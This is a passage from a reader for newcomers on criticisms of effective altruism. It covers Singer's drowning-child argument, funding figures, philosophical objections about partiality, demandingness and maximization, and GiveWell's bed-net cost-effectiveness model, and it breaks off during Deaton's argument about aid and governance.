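# Criticisms of effective altruism and dissenting views within it, including negative utilitarianism, as reading for newcomers

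## What effective altruism claims, and what a criticism of it can target

Effective altruism (EA) is the project of using evidence and reasoning to work out what helps others most, and then doing it. The name also covers the movement that has grown around it since about 2009, made up of charities, grant-makers, conferences, university groups and some tens of thousands of people. The Global Priorities Institute's *Foundational Issues in Effective Altruism* (2022), a course syllabus from an Oxford research centre, defines EA as "a philosophy and social movement". People arguing about EA often misunderstand each other because one side means the philosophy and the other means the movement.

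### The drowning child

The moral argument behind EA is older than either. In November 1971 the philosopher Peter Singer was writing about East Bengal, where poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people into refugees. Britain had given £14.75 million in aid, against more than £275 million in development costs for the Concorde airliner that it would never recover. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, held that well-off individuals, and not only governments, were acting wrongly. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

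1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering by giving to relief organisations, and much of what they would give up, such as clothes they buy only to look well dressed, is not of comparable importance.
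4. So they ought to give that money away, and it is wrong not to.

Singer does not argue for the first premise, and tells readers who reject it that they "need read no further". He supports the second with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning, and clearly should wade in even though it will muddy their clothes. Singer also offers a weaker version of the second premise, which requires people to prevent only *very* bad things, and only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks even this version is enough to require aid to Bengal.

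The premise is radical because neither distance nor the presence of other people who could help lessens anyone's duty. A child ten yards away and a stranger ten thousand miles away have the same claim to help, provided it can reach both, and relief workers on the spot can make sure it does. Singer considers the objection that if everyone gave £5 there would be enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. But not everyone will give £5, so a person who gives more will prevent more suffering.

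It follows that giving to famine relief is a duty, though most people regard it as generosity. Given the state of the world, it also follows that we ought to be "working full time to relieve great suffering", which Singer accepts. A reader who wants to avoid this conclusion can deny that a single rescue from a pond is a fair model for an endless series of them (premise 2), or doubt that donations achieve what donors suppose (premise 3). The first objection is a question for moral philosophy, and the second is mostly one for economists and doctors.

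### From a pledge to a list of causes

In his essay, Singer wrote much more about whether to give than about where. In 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to the charities they consider most effective. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes the idea as treating charity like a maths problem and finding the most lives saved, or the most good done, per dollar. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Singer (2026) credits the pond case with helping to inspire the Oxford group.

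The emphasis on choosing well rests on a factual claim. Giving What We Can's *The 10% Pledge* tells prospective members that the best charities can do 100 times as much good per dollar as others. If so, giving a tenth of a salary to one of the best charities can do ten times as much good as giving the whole salary to one of the others.

After people began comparing charities, they began comparing problems too. *The Introduction to Effective Altruism Handbook*, the Centre for Effective Altruism's free course text, now takes newcomers from global poverty to animals on factory farms, then to existential risks (dangers of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's potential), the long-term future and AI. Most of the reasoning that leads from one topic to the next depends on three ideas.

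One is a test for choosing problems. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, puts it as four plain questions: how many people stand to gain, whether others already have the problem in hand, whether the work would go ahead without EA money, and whether it holds up under testing. The shorthand is importance, neglectedness and tractability. In its usual formal version the test is a product of three ratios:

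good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. An extra million dollars raises spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million and by 0.1% in a field that has $1 billion. Other things equal, it does a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

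Another is expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose one grant will certainly save 10 lives, and another has a 1% chance of saving 2,000. Their expected values are 10 lives and 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 lives. Someone who goes by expected value picks the second grant, despite its 99% chance of saving nobody.

The last is longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or, in its strong form, the overriding one. The future may hold vastly more people than are alive now, and if they count as much as we do, even a small reduction in the probability of extinction has enormous expected value. This reasoning can lead someone who began by supporting mosquito nets to prioritize AI safety, changing only their estimates and not their moral principles. The movement's spending shows that many members have not gone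 that far.

### Where EA and utilitarianism part

EA, as its adherents usually define it, leaves open what the good consists of and whether some acts are forbidden in pursuit of it. Critics often treat it as utilitarianism with money to spend. Utilitarianism is a form of consequentialism, the view that acts are right or wrong according to how good their outcomes are. In its classical version, the good is total happiness minus total suffering, equal amounts of each weigh equally, and one should always maximise the result.

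Singer is a utilitarian, but he wrote the 1972 argument so that non-utilitarians could accept it. It does not require a person to help if that would involve "something that is wrong in itself", so someone who believes that lying or killing is wrong whatever the results can still accept the premise. The argument would not apply in a world with nothing bad left to prevent, whereas a classical utilitarian there would still have to increase total happiness. Singer also cites Thomas Aquinas, who held that whatever a man has in superabundance is owed to the poor. Negative utilitarians, who give suffering more weight than happiness, can likewise join effective altruism while rejecting the classical view that the two count equally.

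In practice, too, the movement asks for much less than utilitarianism does. Giving What We Can counts 11,153 people on its 10% pledge and 22 on its Further Pledge, which is to give away everything above a fixed living allowance.

To compare causes, effective altruists, like utilitarians, add up benefits to different people, count strangers equally and prefer more good to less. Objections to utilitarianism on any of these points therefore apply to effective altruism too. The well-known objection that utilitarians would have to kill one patient to save five others with that patient's organs applies only to effective altruists who are utilitarians.

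### The movement in numbers

Organisations in this network moved about $2 billion to causes they rate as highly effective in 2025, up from about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to Moore (2026), in *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026*. About half came through Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker that went by the name Open Philanthropy until 2025, and about $490 million through the charity evaluator GiveWell. The rest of the network, more than 70 organisations in all, is small by comparison. Moore's rough breakdown by cause:

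| | All organisations | Coefficient Giving | All except Coefficient Giving and GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| Global catastrophic risks, including AI | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Climate change | 5% | not listed | 20% |

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for many years received much more money than AI. The table supports this for the network as a whole, but the network's largest funder spends the most on catastrophic risks. Their share of the total rose from about 20% to about 30% in a single year.

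GiveWell (2026) reports that it directed $427 million in its 2025 accounting year (February to January) and estimates that the programmes it supported will save 86,000 lives.

The number of people involved in EA is harder to measure than the amount of money. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) says that 58,000 people explored EA through its programmes in 2025, 10,000 engaged repeatedly and 4,900 were starting to act on it in a substantial way. Each figure rose by about a quarter after two years of decline, which followed the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, whose founder had been EA's best-known donor. The 58,000 figure is generous because it consists mostly of visitors who opened three or more pages of a website. Moore puts the number of donors at around 86,000, but some people give through several organisations and are counted more than once.

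Nolan and Forlini report that 68.8% of respondents to the movement's 2024 survey were men, 75% were white, 70% leaned left, and the average age was 32.4. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the rest of the movement, and people on its fringes probably answer less often.

### Three things a critic can aim at

A critic may be attacking the principle, the methods or the movement, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

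The principle is that one should do the most good. People disagree with it if they think that they may do less than the most good, that they may put their own children first, or that goods such as justice and happiness do not add up to one quantity. Settling these disagreements takes arguments and test cases, such as Peter Singer's example of a child drowning in a pond, rather than field trials.

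Effective altruists' methods for estimating good are randomised trials, cost-effectiveness models, expected value and the three-part test. A critic can share the aim entirely and still think these methods favour whatever is easy to count. The Global Priorities Institute syllabus gives a week to whether EA focuses too much on the difference one individual makes and too little on institutions, and most of that dispute is about methods.

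The movement consists of people, money and organisations. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) criticises the movement, charging that effective altruists increasingly limit their concern to one another. That charge could be right in every detail without showing that the principle is false. Even if the principle were false, the mosquito nets would still save children.

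Defenders also mix up the targets. In a 2026 memo, the White House accused the movement of putting shrimp over families. Singer responded by pointing to the 340,000 lives that the movement's donors are expected to save. This is a good answer to doubts about the movement's results, but it doesn't address the view that families come first.

### Question, ideology and "EA judo"

Robert Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, concluded from these distinctions that disagreeing about what is effective is not disagreeing with effective altruism. A critic who says that political reform is a better use of money than bed nets accepts the aim and disagrees about the means. Helen Toner had made a related point in a 2014 post, arguing that EA is a question and not an ideology. James Fodor replied in 2019 that it is also an ideology. In 2026, Singer and Olvera both defended EA as essentially a matter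 of asking how to do the most good.

If EA were only a question, one would expect people's answers to diverge as they thought harder about it. In *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, Ballan reports from about 1,850 responses to the 2024 survey that engagement with EA predicts a person's priorities far better than demographics do. Highly engaged members rate AI risk, animal welfare and building the movement higher, and global poverty and climate change lower. Perhaps they were persuaded by good arguments, or learned what they were supposed to think, or perhaps people who were not persuaded drifted away. A single survey cannot separate these explanations. The gap is also not huge, since highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of resources to longtermist causes, against 35.0% for the whole sample. Still, EA seems to be a question with some favourite answers,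 and critics can fairly target those answers even when the question itself is not a fair target.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen coined the phrase "EA judo" for effective altruists' habit of treating every objection as a contribution. They reply that anyone who thinks they are wrong about what does the most good is already one of them, and they ask for evidence. Whether that reply is fair depends on the objection.

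A critic might say that donors hand out nets when changing laws would save more people. A defender can reply that if the critic can show this, the money should go to changing laws instead. That reply is fair, because evidence could settle the question and redirect the money. Laws sometimes do very well by this test. Olvera notes that pesticide bans in Sri Lanka cut suicides by about 70%, and that EA donors have supported work towards such bans.

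A critic might instead say that people in poor countries should decide how to spend money meant for them, even if they save fewer lives with it. This is an objection to effective altruism's aim. A defender can still reply that self-government is also a good, so it should be included in the total to be maximised. But if anything a critic values counts as part of "the good", then "do the most good" means only "do whatever there is most reason to do". Nobody could disagree with that, and it gives no grounds for preferring bed nets to an opera house. To make the aim specific again, the defender has to say how much self-government weighs against a life. In some cases bed nets will then no longer be the best choice, and the critic will have a definite claim to dispute.

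Defenders can answer criticism of the movement's conduct in the same way, by saying "then we will do better". This is a reasonable answer once or twice. Nielsen objects that defenders of failed communist and free-market experiments also say the real thing was never tried, and that if an idea keeps going wrong in practice, the fault may lie in the idea. When people ask others to give based on their estimates, they are vouching for their own judgement. Repeated bad estimates or bad conduct count against that judgement, even if the principle is sound.

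## Is doing the most good the right aim?

The political theorist Jennifer Rubenstein, in *The Lessons of Effective Altruism*, uses the case of Carol Sue Snowden to show how far effective altruists depart from ordinary opinion. Snowden worked for thirty years as a librarian in Columbus, Ohio. She lived frugally, spent her money mostly on books, and at her death left her savings of more than a million dollars to the city's library and seven local schools. Most people would admire the bequest, but an effective altruist would say that although she was right to give the money away, she should have given it elsewhere.

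Behind that verdict lies a comparison that Rubenstein takes from MacAskill. The money that trains one guide dog for one blind American would pay for operations to prevent blindness from trachoma, an eye infection, in 500 people in a poor country. To get from there to a criticism of Snowden takes three claims:

1. Readers in Columbus matter no more than strangers abroad.
2. We can compare the value of library books with the value of eyesight, because both contribute to people's welfare.
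3. A donor whose money would do more good elsewhere should send it elsewhere.

Singer's drowning child argument does not settle whether doing the most good is the right aim, because Snowden did give. Rubenstein accepts that strangers have equal worth, but she doubts that donors must always do the *most* good and that individual welfare is the only good worth counting. She still thinks effective altruists give better than people who follow their passions. A donor who covered one five-hundredth of the cost of a guide dog might struggle to justify that choice to a young adult going blind from trachoma.

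### Friends, neighbours and strangers

One possible answer is that people may, and sometimes must, favour those close to them. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan made this point against MacAskill in a review that *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* (McMahan, 2016) quotes at length. You should console a bereaved friend simply because your friend is in distress, even if you could do more good overall by spending the afternoon another way.

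Effective altruists can accept limits on doing the most good. According to *Each-We Dilemmas and Effective Altruism*, MacAskill defines effective altruism as finding out how to do the most good and doing it without violating side-constraints, which are limits on what one may do in pursuit of a goal. In *Why Not Effective Altruism?*, Chappell (2023) similarly proposes that people can first meet their special obligations, provided these are limited, and then use what is left to do as much good as possible. For example, an American who feels bound to fight racism at home can do that first and then pay for malaria nets in Nigeria.

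That works well for parents, who plainly owe their children something. It fits Snowden less well. She loved the library, but after working for it for thirty years she hardly owed it her savings as well. Her bequest looks more like what Rubenstein calls "intimate donating", which is giving partly to express a relationship, as when an aunt sponsors her niece's dance-a-thon for a cancer charity. Singer allows for this too, since most effective altruists keep some money to spend as they like, and the aunt can use that money to sponsor her niece. Rubenstein accepts this reply. It means the sponsorship comes out of the same budget as a new stereo, but it doesn't imply that the two are alike in other ways.

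A spending allowance covers a dance-a-thon, but not a life's savings. Anyone who thinks Snowden chose well must accept that attachment may decide where most of a person's giving goes, and must then say how many people's sight would have to be at stake before that changed.

### How much to give, and where

Singer's stricter principle would require most people in rich countries to give away most of what they own. Many philosophers reply that a morality that leaves people so little room for their own lives must be mistaken.

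McMahan distrusts this reply because it relies on common opinion. Common opinion once supported slave-owners too, and later generations may judge affluent people's inaction as we judge slavery. That is a fair warning, but it shows only that a very demanding morality could be true, since many unpopular moral views have been false.

Effective altruists have a reply that gives up less, which is to separate two questions that *On the Money* distinguishes, how much to give and where to give it. They could say that morality requires giving only 10% of income, but that people must choose well where that 10% goes. Chappell points out that giving more costs the giver more, which is some excuse for not doing it. Choosing a better charity usually costs nothing extra, so that excuse doesn't apply.

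Horton and Pummer (2017), in *Effective altruism for everyone*, argue for a duty they call conditional effective altruism. Someone who is going to give to charity ought to give where the money will do the most good, even if they were free not to give at all. Horton and Pummer compare this to a case in which someone could save either one stranger or five by sacrificing an arm. That person may be free to keep the arm, but if they are going to sacrifice it, it would be wrong to save only the one.

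### Horton's all-or-nothing problem

The conditional duty seems to have a perverse consequence, which Joe Horton identified in 2017. Two children face a deadly threat. A bystander can do nothing, save one child at the cost of both arms, or save both children at the cost of both arms. The reasoning then goes:

1. Doing nothing is permissible, because two arms are a great deal to ask of anyone.
2. Saving only one child is wrong, because saving both costs no more.
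3. If one option is permissible and another is wrong, a person ought to take the permissible one rather than the wrong one.
4. So the bystander ought to save neither child rather than save only one.

By this argument, a bystander who dislikes one of the children and will save either the other or nobody should let both die. The same reasoning leads to an equally bad conclusion about charity. If keeping the money is permissible and giving it to a mediocre charity is wrong, then donors who won't consider the best charities should keep their money, and Snowden should have spent hers on herself.

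Horton's own solution is that doing nothing is not always permissible. A bystander who is willing to lose both arms to save one child cannot use that loss to justify not saving two. He therefore ought to save both, and failing that he ought to save one. Pummer (2019), in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, raises two objections. First, nobody could go beyond the call of duty, because everyone who makes a sacrifice was willing to make it and so, according to Horton, had to. Second, selfish people would have weaker duties, which is surely mistaken. If two bystanders both keep their arms, only the one who was willing to lose them has acted wrongly.

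Pummer instead denies that if one option is permissible and another is wrong, you ought to choose the permissible one. His counterexample has two buttons. The first saves a hundred children. The second saves the same hundred and also spares another child the loss of a foot. Pressing either drops the presser into a pit of red-hot coals, so nobody has to press one. Pressing the first is wrong, but only because pressing the second would also save the foot with no greater sacrifice. It is still far better than pressing neither, so it would be absurd to tell someone who refuses to press the second button that he must let a hundred children die.

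Pummer's rule for the original case is to save both children or neither, but a bystander who is not going to save both may save one or neither. When there are more options and the best is ruled out, the rule applies again to those that remain. Someone who could save three children, but has ruled that out, may save two or none, but not just one.

This removes the perverse advice. Conditional effective altruists can say that Snowden should have chosen a better charity without saying that she should have kept the money. But their view would permit her bequest only if she had first ruled out every charity between the eye surgeons and the Columbus library.

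The conditional duty also leaves out most of what Singer wanted to establish. He argued that it is wrong not to give, but the conditional duty requires nothing of someone who never gives, while a librarian who gave everything violates it. In *Effectiveness and Demandingness*, Berkey (2020) argues that the duty applies to only a narrow range of charitable gifts, and that effective altruists therefore also need at least fairly demanding duties to give. The duty applies when both options require the same sacrifice from the giver, so it may not cover Snowden, who would have lost something she cared about by sending her savings to strangers.

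In *Are we conditionally obligated to be effective altruists?*, Sinclair (2018) doubts that rescue cases support such a broad duty. These cases may show only that we must satisfy people's claims on us, and perhaps not that we must always help the greater number. Pummer finds it incredible that it could be wrong to sacrifice your arms to save a few people rather than many, but fine to spend your money that way.

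### Williams on integrity

The British philosopher Bernard Williams attacked utilitarianism in the 1970s, and his arguments still supply much of the case against EA. He objected less to how much utilitarianism demands than to "negative responsibility", the idea that people are as responsible for evils they could have prevented as for those they cause. Someone who accepts this idea must treat their own projects, friendships and commitments as no more important than anybody else's, and must drop them whenever that would do more good. Williams thought this would cut people off from whatever made their lives worth living. John Gray used the argument against Singer in 2015, and Srinivasan and Nakul Krishna made versions of it against EA.

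McMahan answers that the case for EA does not rest on utilitarianism. Neither Singer's pond argument nor a later argument by Peter Unger, which reaches a similar conclusion, depends on it. Critics therefore have to show where those arguments fail, and repeating Williams's objections to utilitarianism is not enough.

He also argues that the objection would justify too much. If having my own life to lead can release me from saving a stranger, it should also release me from the duty not to kill her, provided that killing her mattered as much to my projects as avoiding the rescue does. Nobody accepts that. A defender of Williams can reply that duties not to harm are stricter than duties to help, which most people believe. But that reply relies on the distinction between harming and failing to help, and integrity adds little to it. Defenders of Williams would still have to say how much help a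 person may refuse on these grounds, since writing a cheque is very different from giving up one's life's work.

### Many small benefits against one grave loss

Effective altruists often add up benefits to different people in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). One QALY is a year of life in perfect health. In *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, the philosopher Alice Crary (2021) cites MacAskill's example of a choice between preventing AIDS in ten people and preventing severe arthritis in a hundred. If, to use invented numbers, preventing a case of AIDS gains 20 QALYs and preventing a case of arthritis gains 3, the totals are 200 and 300. Preventing arthritis then comes out as the better choice, even though each AIDS patient stands to lose far more than any arthritis patient. Adding up benefits this way would also favour curing enough headaches over saving one life.

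People who find this unacceptable usually want to compare individuals one at a time and give priority to the person facing the gravest loss. They can still take numbers into account when the losses are similar. Pummer cites survey evidence that the overwhelming majority of people think it wrong to save one person rather than five when all else is equal.

This objection does not support Snowden's choice. Her money bought modest benefits for many readers and schoolchildren, when it could instead have kept hundreds of people from going blind. Someone who refuses to let small benefits outweigh grave losses has more reason than a utilitarian to prefer the eye surgeons. The objection has more force against programmes that help enormous numbers of people slightly. Negative utilitarians raise a related doubt about whether happiness can make up for suffering.

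Adding up benefits can also seem unfair to people who are expensive to help. Mark Goldring, then head of Oxfam GB, said that his charity should not work only where schooling is cheap, such as Bangladesh, because that would abandon children in South Sudan, where the same money sends far fewer to school. Chappell replies that individual children need schooling, and that a group of children has no need for it beyond the needs of its members. In Chappell's hypothetical example, Oxfam educates 100 children in South Sudan when the same money could have educated 1,000 in Bangladesh, and so abandons 900 more children than it had to.

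This is a good reply to anyone who wants every country to get a share. But Goldring also worried about excluding the people who most need help, and you could think that help matters more when it goes to someone worse off. On Chappell's figures, that would justify Oxfam's policy only if a South Sudanese child's schooling mattered more than ten times as much as a Bangladeshi child's. Perhaps it sometimes does, but someone who defends the policy this way should be willing to make that claim.

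### Crary on the view from nowhere

Crary thinks both sides of these disputes should first question their shared assumption that there is a total amount of good to argue about. She accuses effective altruists of a "god's eye" picture of morality, in which people reason best by stepping back from every particular standpoint and surveying the world's value from outside.

Crary's alternative draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch, who studied and taught philosophy at Oxford around the Second World War. In her version of their view, values are real features of the world, but only someone with the right sensitivities can recognise them. For instance, a person with no feeling for humiliation will not see that a joke was cruel, however much neutral information they collect. On this view, acting rightly means responding justly to the situation, which may require helping people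 or giving people what they are owed, even when that conflicts with helping.

Foot held that helping others is one aim within morality, not an outside standard for judging the rest of it. Crary draws the strong conclusion that talk of "the most good" is confused. In her view, someone who rightly keeps a promise when they could have helped a stranger has not produced a morally worse result, because there is no overall ranking on which keeping the promise would score lower.

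Crary also reads Williams differently from McMahan. On her reading, people who take the detached view lose the means of seeing what matters, and rely instead on whatever moral position they already favoured. Her objection is not that the view asks them to sacrifice themselves. In a debate statement in *Open to Debate*, Crary (2024) extends the charge to the movement's vocabulary. She argues that "reason" and "evidence" sound like common sense, but effective altruists use them for a technical programme of randomised trials and welfare economics.

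Chappell is replying to a 2022 essay in which Crary, Carol Adams and Lori Gruen say that EA's metrics cannot capture long-standing structural injustice. He objects that they never explain why. Effective altruists make rough estimates of how bad human extinction would be, and he sees no reason why they couldn't estimate the harms of racism too. They don't need randomised trials to do this, because the historical record of civil rights activism is also evidence.

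That answers the complaint about narrow evidence but not the deeper one, because Chappell assumes that outcomes can be better or worse overall, which Crary denies. Foot's position offers a more promising answer. If helping people is a proper aim within morality, then someone trying to help can ask which kind of help does more, and it is hard to imagine a refined moral sensibility leading anyone to choose one guide dog over 500 operations. Crary's argument would then rule out comparisons between helping and justice, but leave comparisons between ways of helping largely unaffected.

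She would not accept that compromise, because she thinks that even knowing *when* it is right to help takes an engaged social understanding that effective altruists reject. The political half of her case, the institutional critique, does not depend on her theory of value. In *Against Effective Altruism* (2021), the philosophy blog Leiter Reports judged the institutional critique to be the decisive half.

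### Karnofsky's warning

Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell and was for years one of the movement's most influential grant-makers. He used to think that critics should criticize the community, because the core idea was too solid to argue with. In a September post called *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous*, Karnofsky (2022) said he had changed his mind.

He argues that maximising something means putting everything else aside for it, which is a terrible idea unless one is very sure of having picked the right thing. In his view, effective altruists are trying to maximise something they cannot define or measure and do not agree about. Some think that the more people the future contains the better, and others think nearly the opposite. If both groups maximised without restraint, they would be enemies.

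Aiming to do the most good can also undermine honesty. Utilitarians disagree about whether their theory requires them to keep promises and avoid misleading donors. Suppose 80% conclude that it does and 20% that it does not. Karnofsky thinks their community would then be conspicuously untrustworthy, and that its honest members might start to behave worse too, because honesty works best where it is common.

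An obvious objection is that a competent maximiser would avoid lying and feuding, because neither maximises the good. Karnofsky suspects this is true, but he doubts that anyone can prove it convincingly enough to restrain everyone who adopts the idea. He also sees no contradiction in holding that spreading a goal can make it harder to achieve.

Sebo (2024) raises a similar but more general difficulty. A moral theory might be correct even if nobody should accept it in practice. It is much less clear that a practical project can be justified if nobody should adopt it, and effective altruists often defend EA by saying it is a project, not a theory.

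In a 2022 post, Karnofsky said he thought most effective altruists avoided the dangers of maximising because they were moderate people who took a good job, gave generously and otherwise lived much like their neighbours. One commenter replied that the pressures towards moderation were already stronger, because effective altruists want others to like them, have ordinary moral instincts and worry about looking weird. The commenter saw a greater risk that they would forget what was valuable about maximising. FTX collapsed two months after the post, and Karnofsky later said he would now write the reassuring part quite differently.

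Others inside the movement would give up maximising altogether. *Doing good best isn't the EA ideal*, a Forum post from the same month, argues that a group rarely does the most good when each member maximises alone. It also says that maximising breeds elitism by steering everyone towards a few jobs that suit very few people. Nielsen observes that many effective altruists already back away from maximising, and suggests treating EA as something people can hold in different strengths.

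### A weaker claim

Chappell defends a milder view, which he calls "beneficentrism", that promoting the general welfare is deeply important and should be among a person's central projects. It need not be their only project, and it does not override other people's rights. Chappell does not claim that it is a duty, only that people who take it up act better than people who don't. In his view, some acts that go beyond duty are better than others, and a person who picks a worse one has made a mistake, though nobody else has the standing to blame them for it.

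By that standard, Snowden did something admirable but could have done something better. The objections about demandingness and integrity are no longer serious, since nobody has to give up their life's projects. Karnofsky's worry is also weaker, because people with several central aims are less likely to sacrifice everything to one of them.

Chappell's view gives up Singer's conclusion. He allows that we may reasonably criticise a wealthy person who gives nothing, or a spectacularly wasteful gift, but he does not say at what point criticism becomes reasonable. Even this weaker view is more than most donors accept, because following it means comparing charities before choosing one, and few do.

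Rubenstein would still have donors compare organisations, but on broader grounds. She imagines an evaluator something like GiveWell that would also weigh justice, equality, fairness and the power of the people affected to decide for themselves. Its staff would need criteria for comparing organisations with quite different aims, and she leaves open whether anyone can devise them.

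## Can aid be measured, and does measuring it crowd out politics?

Anyone who says that Snowden should have sent her savings abroad is relying on an estimate of what the money would have done there. The best-known estimates come from GiveWell. Some critics think the numbers are wrong, while others think that even accurate numbers would draw donors towards bed nets and away from politics, where they could do more good.

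### How GiveWell prices a life

In August 2025 GiveWell recommended spending $9.6 million to hand out insecticide-treated bed nets in Ituri, a province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC), through the Against Malaria Foundation. It has published the calculation behind the grant (GiveWell 2026).

The estimate begins with randomised trials, which found that distributing nets cut malaria cases by 45% on average, according to GiveWell's *Mass Distribution of Insecticide-Treated Nets (ITNs)* (2023). Researchers then adjust for local conditions. For example, many mosquitoes now resist the older insecticide, though newer nets partly overcome this. For Ituri, they estimated a 50% cut in malaria deaths. They also lowered their estimate of how many people use the nets by 15%, because surveys suggested that people in Ituri use them less than other Congolese do. They deducted a further 15%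 because monitors can seldom check deliveries in person in such an insecure province.

The rest is multiplication, with rounded figures:

1. At $24 for each child under five, $9.6 million reaches 400,000 children.
2. About 24% of them would have slept under a net anyway, which leaves about 300,000.
3. The nets last about 1.5 years, so they provide 450,000 child-years of protection.
4. Without nets, malaria would kill 1.1% of these children a year, or about 5,000 in all.
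5. Nets prevent half of those deaths, or about 2,500.
6. Dividing $9.6 million by 2,500 gives about $3,800 per child's death averted.

The $24 includes the cost of the nets, although an earlier grant had bought them and this one paid only for delivery. After counting older people whom the nets save and making other corrections, GiveWell estimates a cost of $3,700 per life saved. That is within the usual range for its top charities, which GiveWell (2024) put at $3,000 to $5,500.

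To compare nets with cash grants or surgery, a donor also needs a common unit for lives, health and income. GiveWell (2025) assigns "moral weights": 1 unit for doubling one person's consumption for a year, 127 for saving a child aged one to four, and 86 for saving a forty-year-old. At 127 units each, saving 2,500 children is worth as much as doubling about 318,000 people's consumption for a year. After adding the other benefits and corrections, GiveWell concludes that the Ituri grant does 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, which in 2023 was handing out cash.

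For most of the inputs, the researchers also give a range that they think has an even chance of containing the true figure. They then work out how far the multiple of 16 would move if only that input changed:

| Input | Best guess | Range | Resulting multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per child reached | $24 | $18 to $30 | 21 to 13 |
| Children who would have had a net anyway | 24% | 15% to 32% | 18 to 14 |
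| Years of protection | 1.5 | 1.0 to 1.9 | 11 to 21 |
| Yearly death rate from malaria | 1.1% | 0.44% to 1.8% | 6 to 25 |
| Cut in malaria deaths | 50% | 40% to 60% | 13 to 19 |
| Correction for the charity's own performance | −25% | −50% to 0% | 11 to 21 |

The death rate matters most, but nobody knows it well because records of why children die in these places are unreliable. GiveWell relies on modelled estimates and adds deaths to which malaria contributed indirectly. In 2023 it added 0.75 indirect deaths for every direct one, and for the DRC it now adds 0.57. At the bottom of the range, the grant would do 6 times as much good as the benchmark, which was GiveWell's minimum for funding in May 2026. The researchers estimate a one in four chance that the death rate is even lower.

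The table gives no range for the moral weights, but they matter nearly as much. In early 2019 GiveWell gave a child's life 48 units, based on the personal values of its staff. It then paid for a survey of about 2,000 poor people in Ghana and Kenya, who valued saving lives, especially young children's lives, much more highly than the staff had. With the 2019 weight for a child, Ituri's multiple would fall from 16 to roughly 10. GiveWell calls its present weights the product of "ad hoc projects" and says it is still unsatisfied with them. A donor who rejects the weights can still use the $3,700 figure, but only to choose among charities that save lives.

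### Do trial results travel?

In 2015 *Boston Review* published an essay by Singer with replies from economists, philosophers and political theorists. The economist Angus Deaton, who won a Nobel prize that year, wrote the sharpest reply. He objected that estimates of what it costs to save a child's life come from experiments that show only immediate effects, and that what works in one place may fail in another. His example was deworming, a treatment for intestinal parasites that GiveWell recommended, although a review by the Cochrane Collaboration, which compiles medical evidence, had found little support for it. Singer replied that Deaton had left out GiveWell's published answer to that review.

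GiveWell's work on vitamin A supports Deaton's general point. In eleven large trials, most from the 1980s and 1990s, supplements cut young children's deaths by 19% on average. In a March 2026 interview, Stephan Guyenet, a researcher at GiveWell, said that it now models a cut of 1% to 11%, depending on the place, with a median of 4%. Vitamin A seems to work mainly by preventing deaths from measles and diarrhoea, and vaccination has made measles much rarer. It's also hard to tell who is deficient. In a 2021 survey in Nigeria, 54% of children were deficient by one biological marker and 1.2% by another.

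So GiveWell agrees with Deaton that trial results do not transfer automatically, and it cuts this result by nearly four-fifths. It still rates its latest vitamin A grant at 25 times its benchmark, because the supplements cost only a dollar or two per child per year. But each correction makes the estimate depend more on the researchers' judgement and less on the trials, so a donor who gives to vitamin A because "randomised trials show it works" is mostly trusting the judgement of Guyenet and his colleagues.

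They can earn that trust by checking what happened after the money was spent. GiveWell admitted in 2023 that it had paid too little attention to this, and has since done more. *The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC* describes one example. Net campaigns reach Congolese provinces at different times, so researchers compared nearby households on opposite sides of a provincial border when only one side had recently received nets. Malaria infections and child deaths were lower on the side with the recent nets. This is good evidence because it comes from ordinary campaigns in the DRC, though neighbouring provinces may differ in other ways. GiveWell did the analysis itself and has hired an outside researcher to repeat it.

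The evidence for some other parts of the model is much thinner. Based on two studies of past eradication campaigns, GiveWell assumes that children who escape malaria earn more as adults, but it discounts the studies' results by 70%. The Happier Lives Institute's *A dozen doubts about GiveWell's numbers* (2025) examines a version of the model in which this extra income makes up 34% of the total value of preventing malaria. In 2023 GiveWell said it was "nervous" about such a large share. For Ituri the share is 21%, so leaving income out would lower the multiple from 16 to about 13.

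GiveWell also looks for its own mistakes. In late 2023, about five researchers spent two weeks on each of its four top charities, trying to find faults in the research. In *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024), GiveWell guessed that fixing these faults could add $5 million to $40 million in new grants and remove a similar amount of old ones, out of about $325 million that year. Errors of that size are a reason to keep checking but are too small to make the whole ranking worthless.

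### Aid, governments and citizens

Deaton has a deeper objection, which would hold even if every estimate of deaths averted were correct:

1. Governments tend to serve their citizens when they depend on them for taxes and consent.
2. Aid gives governments money and services from elsewhere, so they depend on their citizens less.
3. Bad government is a main cause of poverty and early death.
4. So aid can do lasting harm even when each project works.

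Trials are poorly suited to detecting harm that aid does to a national government, because villages with nets and villages without them have the same one. If aid makes that government worse, both groups suffer and the comparison shows no difference.

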